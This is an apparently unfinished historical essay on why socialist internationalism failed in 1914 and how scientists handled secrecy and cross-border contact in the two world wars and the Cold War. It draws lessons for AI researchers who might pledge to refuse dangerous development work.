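A Bosnian Serb killed the heir to the Austrian throne on 28 June 1914. Few socialists expected a general war to follow, and the French party spent its congress in mid-July debating the general strike in the abstract. Guesde argued that a strike would ruin whichever country was better organised. After Austria sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, the German party called for mass meetings and demanded that its government restrain Austria.

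On 27 July Léon Jouhaux, who led the main French trade union federation, met his German counterpart, Carl Legien, in Brussels, where both were attending a Belgian union congress. Jouhaux asked what the German workers would do about the approaching war. By Jouhaux's account, Legien said nothing. In another version, Legien said that in a war "we shall defend ourselves". Haupt found the reports confused and contradictory, and thought the meeting was probably just a conversation over a meal. He warned against assuming that the whole German party shared Legien's attitude, since the union leaders were on the party's right wing.

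Austria declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and workers in Berlin packed 27 anti-war meetings that day. The Bureau met in Brussels on the 29th and 30th. The delegates decided little, according to the official record of the meeting, which Haupt discovered in the Bureau's archive. Victor Adler, the Austrian leader, said that his party was defenceless and that talk of strikes was fantasy. He argued that a strike would risk thirty years of work for no result. Several delegates were angry with him. Hugo Haase, co-chairman of the German party, thought the Austrians too passive and read out a telegram about the Berlin demonstrations.

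The delegates then spent much of their time on the coming congress. They moved it to Paris and brought it forward to 9 August, although the British objected that their trade unionists could not come at such short notice. Émile Vandervelde, who chaired the meeting, remarked that if the powers took as long to organise the war as socialists took to organise against it, everyone could sleep in peace. Karl Kautsky, the German party's leading theorist, attended and wrote six years later that nobody had asked what to do if war came before the congress.

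The socialists at Brussels were on close and friendly terms, but much of what they told each other was wrong. Haase assured his colleagues that Germany wanted peace, but added that it would have to intervene if Russia did. Jaurès assured them that the French government wanted peace, and said his party's task was to make it restrain Russia. Each man could speak with some authority about his own party, but neither knew what his government was planning. Haase had met the German chancellor three days earlier and come away reassured.

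The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, was better informed about the socialists than they were about him. On 29 July Albert Südekum, a deputy from the German party's right wing, told him in a letter that party leaders in Berlin planned no strike or sabotage. The next day Bethmann told the Prussian cabinet that it had little to fear from the Social Democrats. Haupt judged that the letter destroyed the socialists' most important psychological weapon, their threat to answer warmongering with force. It is still unclear whether Haase knew about the letter.

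A French nationalist shot Jaurès dead in a Paris café on the evening of 31 July. Later that evening the French union federation's committee gave up on calling a general strike. The interior minister seems to have heard at once, because at one in the morning he telegraphed his officials not to arrest the few thousand militants the government had planned to detain if war came. France and Germany both mobilised on 1 August, and the Bureau's secretary postponed the Paris congress until further notice.

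Hermann Müller, a member of the German party's leadership, travelled to Paris that day to find out how the French would vote. He returned on 3 August and told the German deputies that the French would probably support war credits. This weakened the case of those who wanted to vote no, including Haase and Karl Liebknecht. The deputies voted 78 to 14 behind closed doors to approve the credits. Party discipline required the minority to follow, so on 4 August the whole group voted yes in public, and Haase read out a declaration he had opposed. The French socialists voted for their own government's credits the same day. Vandervelde, who had been the International's president, joined the Belgian government.

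The socialist parties of the other warring countries soon did the same, except those in Russia and Serbia, as *1914—The Collapse of the Second International* notes. By November Kautsky had concluded that the International was "not an effective tool in wartime".

### Four explanations

Many socialists at the time blamed nationalist feeling. Rosa Luxemburg thought her comrades had overestimated how far internationalist ideas had reached ordinary workers. But if patriotic workers had forced their leaders to give way, the patriotism should have appeared first, and Haupt's chronology suggests it did not. Workers were still demonstrating for peace in the last days of July, and Haupt dates the great wave of patriotism to the mobilisation of 1 August and after. He suspects that the wave resulted from the socialists' collapse rather than causing it. Two French labour leaders dated it to 31 July, but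 they were writing four years later and had reason to make excuses for the failure.

Nationalism still mattered, because socialists knew that war would bring it. Friedrich Engels had predicted in 1882 that a European war would overwhelm the German party with chauvinism, and a Dutch delegate wrote in his report for the Vienna congress that national feeling would be stronger than anything else once war began. The leaders understood that they could act only before then, but in the last week of July they waited too long for fear of acting too early.

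Mulholland (2015), in *‘Marxists of Strict Observance’?*, argues that the parties were trying to apply their principles, not abandoning them, because socialist doctrine had long allowed for national defence. The record from 1870 onwards supports him. Bebel and Jaurès disagreed at Stuttgart about strikes, but both accepted that a nation could defend itself. Haase put the German case to a French socialist in Brussels: "What the Prussian boot means to you the Russian knout means to us." Mulholland adds that modern war made it hard to distinguish aggressors from defenders, so socialists on both sides could claim in good faith that their own country was defending itself.

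The governments knew about the exception and used it. Bethmann wanted Russia to appear the aggressor, partly because he knew how German socialists felt about the tsar. Germany had already declared war on Russia and France when the socialist deputies voted, but they still called the war defensive. But the exception did not force anyone to vote for war credits. Serbia had the clearest claim to be defending itself, since Austria had attacked it, and Serbian socialists still refused to support the credits.

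Francisco Herreros offered a third explanation in *The Dilemma of Social Democracy in 1914* (2003). *The Second International* (Ugur Cinar and Cinar, 2014) summarises his argument: both parties were pacifist and would have preferred to vote together against war credits, but each expected the other to vote in favour. They were in an assurance game, and neither had assurance that the other would vote against. Müller's trip looks like good evidence for this, because the German opponents of the war lost ground when he reported what the French would do. On this account, the parties failed because they lacked information that better communication might have supplied.

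This was probably not the main cause. The information Müller brought the Germans was correct, but it made a joint refusal less likely. Haupt thinks the purpose of his mission remains unexplained, and that people played it up during the war to distract from their own responsibility. The German majority was also very large, and Südekum had promised the government a quiet labour movement five days before Müller reported. Some of the 78 deputies in that majority might have changed their minds if they had been sure that the French would refuse too, but probably too few to reverse the result. A joint refusal on 4 August would not have stopped the war either, because neither party had a majority in parliament and the armies were already mobilising. If coordination could have achieved anything, it would have had to come earlier, over strikes.

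To explain the failure of 1914, Ugur Cinar and Cinar argue that the French and German parties wanted different things from the International because they faced different constraints at home. The German party depended on its voters and had learned that opposing a popular war could lose it support. After it opposed the annexation of Alsace and Lorraine, its membership fell from 13,147 to 6,225 in a year. After it refused money for a colonial war in Africa in 1906, it fell from 79 seats to 43. Its trade unions had large funds and legal protection to lose, and bad memories of strikes. Employers had locked out at least 32,000 workers in four German cities after the May Day stoppages of 1906. The French party was weaker and had united only in 1905. It had good reasons to press for a general strike, because it had to win over independent unions that believed in the idea and had used strikes successfully.

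This explains the vague wording at Stuttgart and the defeat of the strike proposal at Copenhagen very well. It explains August 1914 less well, because two parties with such different constraints cast the same vote. The French unions had been the most eager for a general strike, yet they dropped the idea before Germany had declared war on France. Ugur Cinar and Cinar reply that German reluctance made the French afraid that nobody would restrain Germany. That is plausible, but it again relies on the distrust that Herreros described.

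The Serbian and Russian socialists who refused to support the war had few seats and no large legal organisation like the German one to protect. A small party has less to lose by keeping an unpopular promise, so their refusal gives some further support to the argument about domestic constraints. But their small size also meant that they had little power to stop the war.

The evidence on timing suggests that each explanation applies to a different stage. Domestic constraints kept the parties from making a plan before 1914. When the crisis came, the national-defence exception made it easy for each party to support its government, and distrust weakened those who might have held out. Nationalist enthusiasm seems to have come last. A sincere promise to consult one another was unlikely to survive these pressures, and better communication in the final week would probably not have saved it.

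### The Jolly George and the Councils of Action

Six years later British workers did refuse to help a war. In late April 1920 Poland launched an offensive against Soviet forces in Ukraine, and on 10 May dockers in London refused to load the *Jolly George*, a ship due to carry munitions to Poland. The men who supplied the ship's coal refused to fuel it. The dockers had checked that their union would support them, and Ernest Bevin, one of its leaders, backed the action. Within days the owners had the munitions taken off the ship.

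By early August the Red Army had driven the Poles back towards Warsaw, and British ministers warned Moscow that they would help Poland if the advance went on. On 9 August the leaders of the Trades Union Congress and the Labour Party responded by threatening to use "the whole industrial power of the organised workers" to defeat a war with Soviet Russia. They set up a national Council of Action, and some 350 local councils followed. A few days later a conference of about a thousand delegates authorised the national council to call a general strike.

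The refusal held partly because the national-defence exception did not apply. Nobody had attacked Britain or was about to, and after four years of war the public had little desire to fight another one on Poland's behalf. The dockers also had only to leave certain crates on the quay, and everyone could see whether they had done so. They did not need to stop a war or agree on its causes. Their union supported them, and British unions together had about eight million members, twice as many as in 1914. Because the country was at peace, the government could not impose martial law or send strikers to the front.

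British workers also did not need anyone on the other side to act. In 1914 a German who refused to fight had to worry that the French or the Russians would fight anyway. In 1920 the Red Army was marching on Warsaw and Soviet workers were doing nothing to stop it, but a British docker lost very little if they never did. Many of the dockers sympathised with the Soviet government, so this was solidarity with one side of a war rather than a mutual promise of restraint. The case is better evidence about refusal than about whether rivals can trust each other.

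The effect on policy is harder to judge. The dockers kept one cargo of munitions out of the war, but Poland had other suppliers, above all France. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, had already withdrawn British troops from northern Russia and opened trade talks with the Soviet government, and he showed little desire for a new war. On 10 August he advised the Poles to accept Soviet peace terms. The Polish army then defeated the Red Army outside Warsaw in mid-August, which removed the reason for British intervention before anyone tested the strike threat. The threat probably strengthened the ministers who wanted to stay out and made it politically risky for the others to press their case, but it probably would not have changed the mind of a government determined to fight.

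Determined governments could also find ways around refusal. Dockers in Danzig, the port that handled much of Poland's overseas trade, refused to unload munitions that summer as well. Poland later built its own port a few miles along the coast, at Gdynia.

### How far the comparison with AI researchers goes

AI researchers who promise to oppose dangerous development could easily repeat the mistake made at Stuttgart. A pledge to take whatever action seems most effective will attract people who would resign, people who would write a letter and people who would do nothing. To be useful in a crisis, the pledge would have to name the work that signatories will withhold, the event that obliges them to withhold it, and the evidence that would show whether researchers in the other country have done the same. Fewer people would sign a pledge that specific, as Vaillant and Hardie found at Copenhagen.

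Race framing also lets each side see its own effort as defensive. An American researcher can believe that the United States must stay ahead because China would misuse the technology, while a Chinese researcher can believe that China must catch up because America is trying to hold it back. Both can be sincere, as Haase and Jaurès were. The two men trusted each other, but their friendship did not help because the danger came from governments whose plans neither of them knew. Scientists from rival countries who meet to discuss AI safety have the same problem if they report only their own good intentions and their impressions of their leaders.

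Südekum's letter may also have a modern counterpart. If staff at an AI company threaten to stop work, their managers and the government will try to find out whether they mean it, and a few private reassurances from senior colleagues could make the threat worthless. The socialists feared losing an organisation that had taken decades to build, and people at an AI company may feel a similar fear if they believe that their company is more careful than its rivals and must survive to do any good.

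The comparison is weaker on numbers. The International counted on five million organised workers and had to mobilise them in large numbers to have any effect. Frontier AI staff number in the thousands, so they could agree on a plan far more easily, but a government could also identify, pressure or replace them more easily. They don't answer to voters, so they are free of the pressure that Ugur Cinar and Cinar describe, but critics can object that nobody elected them. In some ways they resemble the London dockers more than the German deputies, because they handle something that the state wants and cannot immediately get elsewhere. But the dockers could tell shells from machine parts, while a researcher who improves a general-purpose model often cannot tell which uses the work will serve.

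Pay is another difference. A German worker who struck in 1914 risked his family's food. Well-paid AI specialists can live for months or years on their savings, so refusal would cause them less hardship, although those who own shares in their employer may have much more money to lose.

Mass conscription is the most important difference between 1914 and the AI race. Bebel's strongest argument was that the state would call up the strikers before they could strike, and Adler told the Brussels meeting that anyone who refused to work would face martial law. No government is drafting AI researchers, and a researcher in California or Beijing who stops work today leaves no comrade alone at the front. The AI race has also lasted for years already, while the socialists had twelve days between the Austrian ultimatum and the vote on war credits. AI researchers therefore have time to agree in advance on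 what they would refuse to do. However, the socialists also had almost seven years after the Stuttgart congress to agree on a general strike, and when the war began they had still left the question to their next congress.

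## Scientists in two world wars: manifestos, boycotts and a failed secrecy pact

Scientists, like socialists, had organized internationally before 1914. Between 1860 and 1899 they founded 23 international unions for separate disciplines, and then an umbrella International Association of Academies, according to *A History of Universalism* (Somsen, 2008). Unlike the socialists, they had never promised to stop a war. But many of them believed that research belonged to all humanity and that their cooperation was a model for nations. The First World War tested whether they would still treat scientists in enemy countries as colleagues. Shortly before the Second, a few physicists went further and asked laboratories in several countries to keep a dangerous discovery secret.

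### The Manifesto of the Ninety-Three

In August 1914 German troops burned part of the Belgian university town of Louvain, including the university library, which outraged foreign newspapers. Ninety-three prominent Germans replied on 4 October with an appeal "To the Civilized World", drafted by the playwright Ludwig Fulda and published in ten languages. Each section began "It is not true". The signatories denied that Germany had caused the war or wrongly invaded Belgium, that its soldiers had harmed Belgian civilians except in self-defence, and that they had treated Louvain brutally or broken international law. They also denied that anyone could fight German militarism without fighting German culture, arguing that the army had always protected that culture.

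Metzler (1996) notes in *„Welch ein deutscher Sieg!“* that 58 of the signatories were professors, almost half of them natural scientists or physicians. They included Wilhelm Röntgen, who discovered X-rays, the chemist Fritz Haber, and Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory. Many, including Planck, had not read the text, and hearing who else was signing was enough to persuade them.

International experience had not kept these men from signing. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had actively promoted scientific cooperation, and he and two other signatories had taken part in a professorial exchange with the United States. These cases are weak evidence that contact does no good, because the organisers wanted famous names and famous professors were the ones who travelled. But they show that a man could spend years building ties abroad and still sign such a text within ten weeks of the outbreak of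 war.

Georg Friedrich Nicolai, a physiologist in Berlin, wrote a counter-appeal with the astronomer Wilhelm Foerster, who had signed the manifesto and quickly regretted it. They asked educated people in every country to work for a peace that would not cause future wars, and hoped that Europe would unite. Several people said they sympathised, but only Albert Einstein and the philosopher Otto Buek joined them in signing, and the appeal was not published at the time. In 1915 Einstein asked a Dutch colleague whether scientists too must have convictions that depended only on where they lived.

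Planck's answer was more divided, because he sincerely valued international science but made an exception for national defence. In the spring of 1915 he told Hendrik Lorentz, a physicist in the neutral Netherlands, that scholars had no more urgent task than to resist the growing hatred between peoples. In an open letter to Lorentz a year later, he cautiously distanced himself from the manifesto and declared that parts of intellectual and moral life lay beyond the struggles of nations. But he also wrote that while the war lasted, Germans had only one task, to serve their country with all their strength.

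By 1921, 60 of the 76 signatories still alive had expressed some degree of regret, according to The New York Times. Germany had lost the war by then, so they risked much less by expressing it.

### The Allied replies

Somsen argues that British and French scholars objected to the signatories' denial of what the Allies considered established facts, not to their loyalty to Germany, since the scholars felt the same duty to their own countries. In their view, a scientist who would deny such facts for his government had destroyed his own credibility. The Paris Academy of Sciences expelled the members who had signed.

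Some French scientists went on to attack German science itself. Kleinert (1978), in *Von der Science allemande zur Deutschen Physik*, describes a series of 23 articles on the subject that began in the newspaper Le Figaro in April 1915. The physiologist Albert Dastre complained that Germans had put a national label on science, which belonged to everyone, and then argued at length that Germany had contributed little to it. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that Germans excelled at rigorous deduction but lacked the intuition that finds new principles. He concluded that German science should be to French science what a mason is to an architect. Two decades later, Nazi physicists also claimed that physics had a national character.

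Others refused to join in. The physiologist E. Gley called it nonsense to speak of a German or a French science. Grasset, a professor of medicine at Montpellier, told his German colleagues that being a great chemist did not give anyone special authority on declarations of war or broken treaties.

### Seven years of exclusion

In October 1918, with the war almost over, an inter-Allied conference in London resolved unanimously to have no contact with German scientists, either personally or through the academies. The delegates would resume contact only if the Central Powers renounced the political methods that had led to wartime atrocities. According to the historian Robert Fox, delegations from twelve Allied nations took part in this conference and two later ones, and by July 1919 they had created the International Research Council to run world science through new unions for each discipline.

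The exclusion covered much more than membership. Schroeder-Gudehus (2022), in *Vorausgeschickt*, lists its terms: scientists from the defeated countries could not give guest lectures, attend international congresses, publish in journals or exchange them, or work in international institutes. *The boycott against German scientists and the German language after World War I* records that Allied doctors replaced an international anti-tuberculosis association founded in Berlin with a new union based in Paris. The break also held back research on both sides, an effect that economists have since measured.

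The victors disagreed about the Council's purpose. American scientists expected to readmit Germany after suitable reforms, while the French and Belgians saw the Council as a security pact against it. Neutral academies joined to avoid isolation, then lobbied for the Germans' return. Even on the winning side, the ban lost support fairly early. In August 1922, a conference of the Australian National Research Council unanimously favoured ending it, according to the newspaper report *The ban should be lifted*. Physiology News reports that the organisers of the 1923 physiology congress in Edinburgh wanted a truly international meeting, although French and Belgian physiologists threatened to stay away if Germans came.

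The German academies could have shortened their exclusion by withdrawing the manifesto, but Planck told Lorentz in 1923 that this was impossible. He admitted that the text contained gross errors. But he thought a retraction would look as if hardship had driven German scholars to abandon their belief that Germany was not solely to blame for the war. He preferred to rebuild relations through quiet friendships between individual scholars in the same field.

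The Council dropped the exclusion clause in the summer of 1926, when European governments were seeking reconciliation and Germany was about to enter the League of Nations. It invited the Germans to join, but they declined. They wanted a seat on the executive committee and the right to use German in meetings. Haber complained that the invitation had the same form as the one sent to Siam, although Germany still claimed a leading position in science.

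Haber's remark fits an argument that the historian Paul Forman made in 1973 and Somsen adopts. Forman compared international science to the Olympic Games, which celebrate the brotherhood of nations and also let each nation count its medals. A country can prove that its science is great only by a standard that other countries accept, so even a nationalist needs international congresses and prizes. On this view, scientists who praised internationalism were often serving national prestige and did not have to change their values much in 1914.

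The reaction to the Nobel prizes announced in November 1919 supports Forman. The Swedish academy gave prizes to Planck, Haber and the physicist Johannes Stark, partly to signal its displeasure with the Allied boycott. A Berlin newspaper greeted the news with the headline "What a German victory!", which Metzler uses as her title. In Stockholm the following summer, Planck toasted harmonious cooperation in international science. Yet all his nominators from 1915 onwards had been German, whereas the eleven scientists who nominated him in 1914 had included foreigners.

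Forman's argument explains academies and official delegates better than it explains Lorentz, who kept writing to both sides, or Einstein, who rejected nationalism altogether. It still implies that frequent international conferences are poor evidence of solidarity. American and Chinese AI researchers who publish at the same meetings may be pursuing a common project, measuring their countries against each other, or both.

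### Szilard's proposal to Joliot

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, began to worry about nuclear weapons in 1933, before anyone knew how to make one. He had thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron strikes an atomic nucleus and releases more neutrons, which strike other nuclei. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also found secrecy alien to science. Szilard predicted that action would seem "premature" to many people until it was too late.

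This account comes mainly from *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on the physicists' letters and cables. In January 1939 news reached New York that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin had split uranium nuclei with neutrons, a process called fission. If each fission released enough new neutrons, uranium could sustain a chain reaction. Szilard urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard recalled that both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real.

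On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris he rightly suspected of studying fission. He explained that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, especially in the hands of certain governments, and that some physicists were considering whether to withhold results. He said he would send a cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own work on uranium and asked for help for a refugee colleague, but said nothing about secrecy. The French learned from this that they had a competitor. They waited some weeks for Szilard's cable, concluded that he had dropped the idea, and reported in the journal Nature in mid-March that fission does release neutrons.

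Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had just found the same thing. They finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold them back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to wait. When the French paper arrived, Fermi saw no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was possible.

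On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a detailed plan to his friend Hans Halban in Joliot's group. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, promptly agreed. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, doubted the plan would work but went along with it.

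Joliot's group cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because they had read that the American press had already reported the Washington group's neutron results. Szilard explained that those results concerned a different, harmless kind of neutron, and asked again. Joliot replied that he favored publishing now. On 7 April his group sent Nature an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), and the Americans gave up on secrecy and released their own papers.

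The French later recalled several reasons for not joining the pact. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and disliked secrecy on principle. The group feared that others would publish first and that they would lose credit and perhaps the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They could hardly believe that every laboratory would keep an unprecedented pact, particularly one that came, as far as they knew, from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have been more persuasive. The French also expected copies of any private papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. Like Fermi and Bohr, they thought a bomb was many years away, because nobody had seriously considered separating the rare kind of uranium it would need.

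Nature printed the estimate on 22 April. In Germany, the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry about it, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the War Office. George Thomson warned the British government. Igor Kurchatov and other Soviet physicists wrote to their Academy of Sciences about uranium at around the same time, perhaps for the same reason. Official research programmes followed in Britain and Germany. Silence in Paris would probably have delayed these programmes but not prevented them, because Germans had discovered fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves.

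Szilard's pact was an agreement among scientists in friendly countries to keep secrets from their rivals, and he never asked physicists in Germany or the Soviet Union to join. It failed even though such an agreement is much easier than one between rivals.

### The American censorship of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans kept publishing. Szilard and Einstein had persuaded the US government to set up a uranium committee, but it did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

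Szilard had already begun. In February he had asked the *Physical Review* to hold back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor, and in April he persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the measurement, Fermi lost his temper. He kept it quiet only after George Pegram, the senior physicist who had decided against secrecy a year earlier, asked him to.

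That figure may have been the most valuable thing the Americans withheld. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart believes publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is far from certain, because the German project had other troubles, but the American paper would have exposed the error.

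The informal system still had gaps. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could produce a new fissionable element, later named plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay it. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a Berkeley paper on the first step of that process, because its authors had not seen the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

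By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a more reliable system. As chairman of a new subcommittee of the National Research Council, he asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission before publication. His committee released the harmless papers and showed the others only to a limited number of researchers. Journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission without any government involvement.

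During the war, Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American scientists no longer appeared in the journals, and concluded that the United States must have a secret programme.

### Why secrecy held at home and failed abroad

Breit had an advantage over Szilard because nearly all important American physics passed through one journal. A few editors could stop a paper even if its author had never heard of the scheme. Szilard needed silence in four countries, where no editor had such power, and one published paper was enough to end the secret everywhere. If eight laboratories each had an independent 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all eight would do so would be 0.9^8, or about 43%.

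Both plans promised to protect researchers' credit, but the promise was easier to trust from Breit. Joliot had to trust several foreign laboratories not to exploit his silence, while an American in 1940 had to trust a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Scientists cared a great deal about priority even when they were generous to one another. *Bringing the news of fission to America* (Stuewer, 1985) describes how Bohr, when he brought the news in January 1939, took trouble to protect Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch's claim to have explained fission. Szilard also noticed that secrecy hurt young researchers most, since they had no reputation yet, and he suggested paying them extra.

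The biggest difference, though, may have been the date. Joliot gave his answer five months before the war, and Breit's committee started work as the French army was collapsing. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but the country was now "essentially on a war basis". By then, British physicists also wanted the Americans to stop publishing. In June 1940, scientists in friendly countries could probably have kept the kind of pact that failed in April 1939, so the border between them explains only part of the failure.

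Fear of a German bomb persuaded physicists to keep their results secret in 1940, but it did nothing to stop an American bomb. Szilard withheld results while urging his government to support the research. He later helped to build the reactor programme and, from inside the Manhattan Project, protested against using the bomb. The physicists of 1940 showed that a research community can organise itself quickly, withhold valuable work and enforce its own rules, but they did so to keep their side ahead. National defence, which had driven scientists apart in 1914, gave them the discipline that Szilard's international appeal had lacked.

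Joliot and Fermi both resisted Szilard's call for secrecy, partly because they held to the ideal of international science and believed that scientists owed their results to the whole world. AI researchers who publish freely to stay in touch with foreign colleagues may face the same conflict between openness and secrecy.

### Friendship under occupation and after

In September 1941 Werner Heisenberg, a leader of German uranium research, visited his old mentor Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. People later gave different explanations of the visit, as Krige describes in *The “Problem of Evil” and Postwar Scientific Cooperation in Europe*. The journalist Robert Jungk suggested in 1956 that Heisenberg had come to propose that physicists everywhere renounce nuclear weapons. Bohr remembered Heisenberg saying that Germany would win the war, and came away with the firm impression that Germany was doing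 everything it could to develop the bomb under Heisenberg's leadership.

Historians still argue about what Heisenberg meant. If he did intend such an offer, he failed to get it across to Bohr, despite their years of friendship. He spoke in vague terms, as an official visitor from an occupying power, and Bohr had no way to check what he meant.

Their relationship survived, though damaged. After Jungk's book appeared, Bohr drafted several letters to correct the story, one as late as 1962, but never sent any. Krige attributes his silence to the postwar wish for reconciliation and to Bohr's belief in scientific internationalism. Hahn and Meitner, who had worked together in Berlin until she had to flee, also kept writing to each other, although she was aghast when he compared the American occupation of Germany to what Germans had done in other countries.

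Allied scientists did not organise another boycott after 1945, though many despised how their German colleagues had behaved under Hitler. Western governments wanted West Germany as an ally against the Soviet Union, and European physicists needed to pool their money to compete with the Americans. In 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi proposed the European laboratory that became CERN. He left out nuclear reactors because he wanted Germans to be able to join, and occupation law barred them from working with reactors that could make fuel for weapons.

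## Cold War meetings between American and Soviet scientists

By 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had tested hydrogen weapons. Scientists could no longer keep such weapons from governments, but they could still discuss how to control them. That July the philosopher Bertrand Russell published a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before his death. It warned that nuclear war could end human life and asked scientists from East and West to meet "not as members of this or that nation" but as human beings. Joliot, who had declined Szilard's secrecy pact in 1939, also signed the manifesto. Two years later 22 scientists, including Szilard, met in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, at the home of Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist who paid for the meeting.

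This was the first of the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1995 the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the physicist Joseph Rotblat, its long-serving secretary-general. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares the conferences with recent meetings between Chinese and Western AI scientists. He credits the Pugwash conferences with influencing several treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. The evidence for these claims is uneven, and the Soviet Union violated the biological convention from the day it took effect.

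### How Pugwash worked

Participants attended as individuals and spoke in private. In a press statement, Pugwash (1963) described the conferences as "frank and informal discussions". *Pugwash 1962*, by the physicist Freeman Dyson (1962), describes that August's meeting in Cambridge as small and limited to one subject. A Soviet physicist could suggest an idea there without committing the Soviet government to it, and an American could report the idea to the US government without having negotiated anything. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) calls this second-track diplomacy, another name for Track 2 dialogue, and adds that its influence is hard to assess because it is informal and many nuclear records are secret.

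The participants were not fully independent of their governments. According to *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), American delegates sometimes kept in close touch with the White House to gain credibility with foreign colleagues. In the early 1960s the State Department also barred members of an official advisory board on arms control from pursuing separate contacts with Soviet scientists through Pugwash. Szilard (1960) was happy to keep officials informed. In a letter to William Foster, who soon became head of the American arms control agency, he promised to suggest that the organisers of new talks with Soviet scientists tell Foster about them.

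The Soviet state had much tighter control over its scientists. Zilinskas (2016) explains in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, had to approve the president and vice-presidents of the Academy of Sciences. The party's Central Committee approved the directors of research institutes through its secretariat. The party had therefore accepted any Soviet scientist senior enough to influence policy.

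American critics called Pugwash a communist front, while Soviet hardliners thought it served Western imperialism. Eaton, who openly admired Khrushchev, made the American charge easier to believe. In September 1960 he told the press that the next conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. Sachse found that the strongest reaction to this statement came from the three American members of Pugwash's organising committee, not from officials in Washington.

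### The test ban treaty of 1963

A ban on nuclear tests was little use unless each side could catch the other cheating, so scientists had an official role early on. In 1957 American diplomats suggested that experts from East and West design a monitoring system. Khrushchev called this a delaying tactic, while President Eisenhower insisted that the experts agree before political talks began, according to a history in Physics Today. The experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958, and both countries suspended testing later that year.

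The difficulty was that an underground explosion can look like a small earthquake. The Americans wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that in August 1960 the Soviets offered three inspections when the Americans had suggested 20. The Soviets withdrew that offer in November 1961 and walked out of the talks two months later, after 353 meetings.

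At a Pugwash conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way round this problem. Each country would install automatic seismic stations in sealed containers, or "black boxes", and regularly hand them over to an international authority, which would check them and analyse the records. By December the Soviet government had adopted the idea and offered to place three of the boxes on its territory, and Khrushchev was again willing to accept a few inspections. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the Americans considered three too few and asked for eight to ten.

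The boxes did not convince Western governments. A British minister told Parliament that they would help detect tremors but could not identify all of them, so some inspections would still be necessary (Hansard, *HC Deb 19 December 1962 vol 669 c183W*, 1962). Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, argued with Russell about the scheme in The New York Times. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 117635* describes a letter in which Rotblat offered to correct the facts without breaking the conference's rules on confidentiality.

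The documents show that the idea went from a private meeting to a Soviet negotiating position in about three months, but they do not trace it to the treaty. The governments reached agreement in August 1963 by leaving out the problem that the Pugwash scientists had tried to solve. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but left underground tests legal, so it needed neither black boxes nor inspectors. Von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*, blame the exemption for underground tests on Soviet fear of inspections and on American opponents of a ban, who exaggerated how well the Soviets could muffle explosions by setting them off in huge caverns.

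The rival explanation is that the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both leaders into making a deal. *Scientific Federal Agencies & the United States Negotiation for the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2017) starts its account of the negotiations there. The timing supports this explanation, since the talks had failed for years before the crisis and succeeded within ten months of it. Pugwash probably helped keep a test ban under discussion and narrow the disagreement over inspections, but fear of war better explains why the leaders signed. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though both countries kept developing weapons through underground tests.

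### The missile defence treaty of 1972

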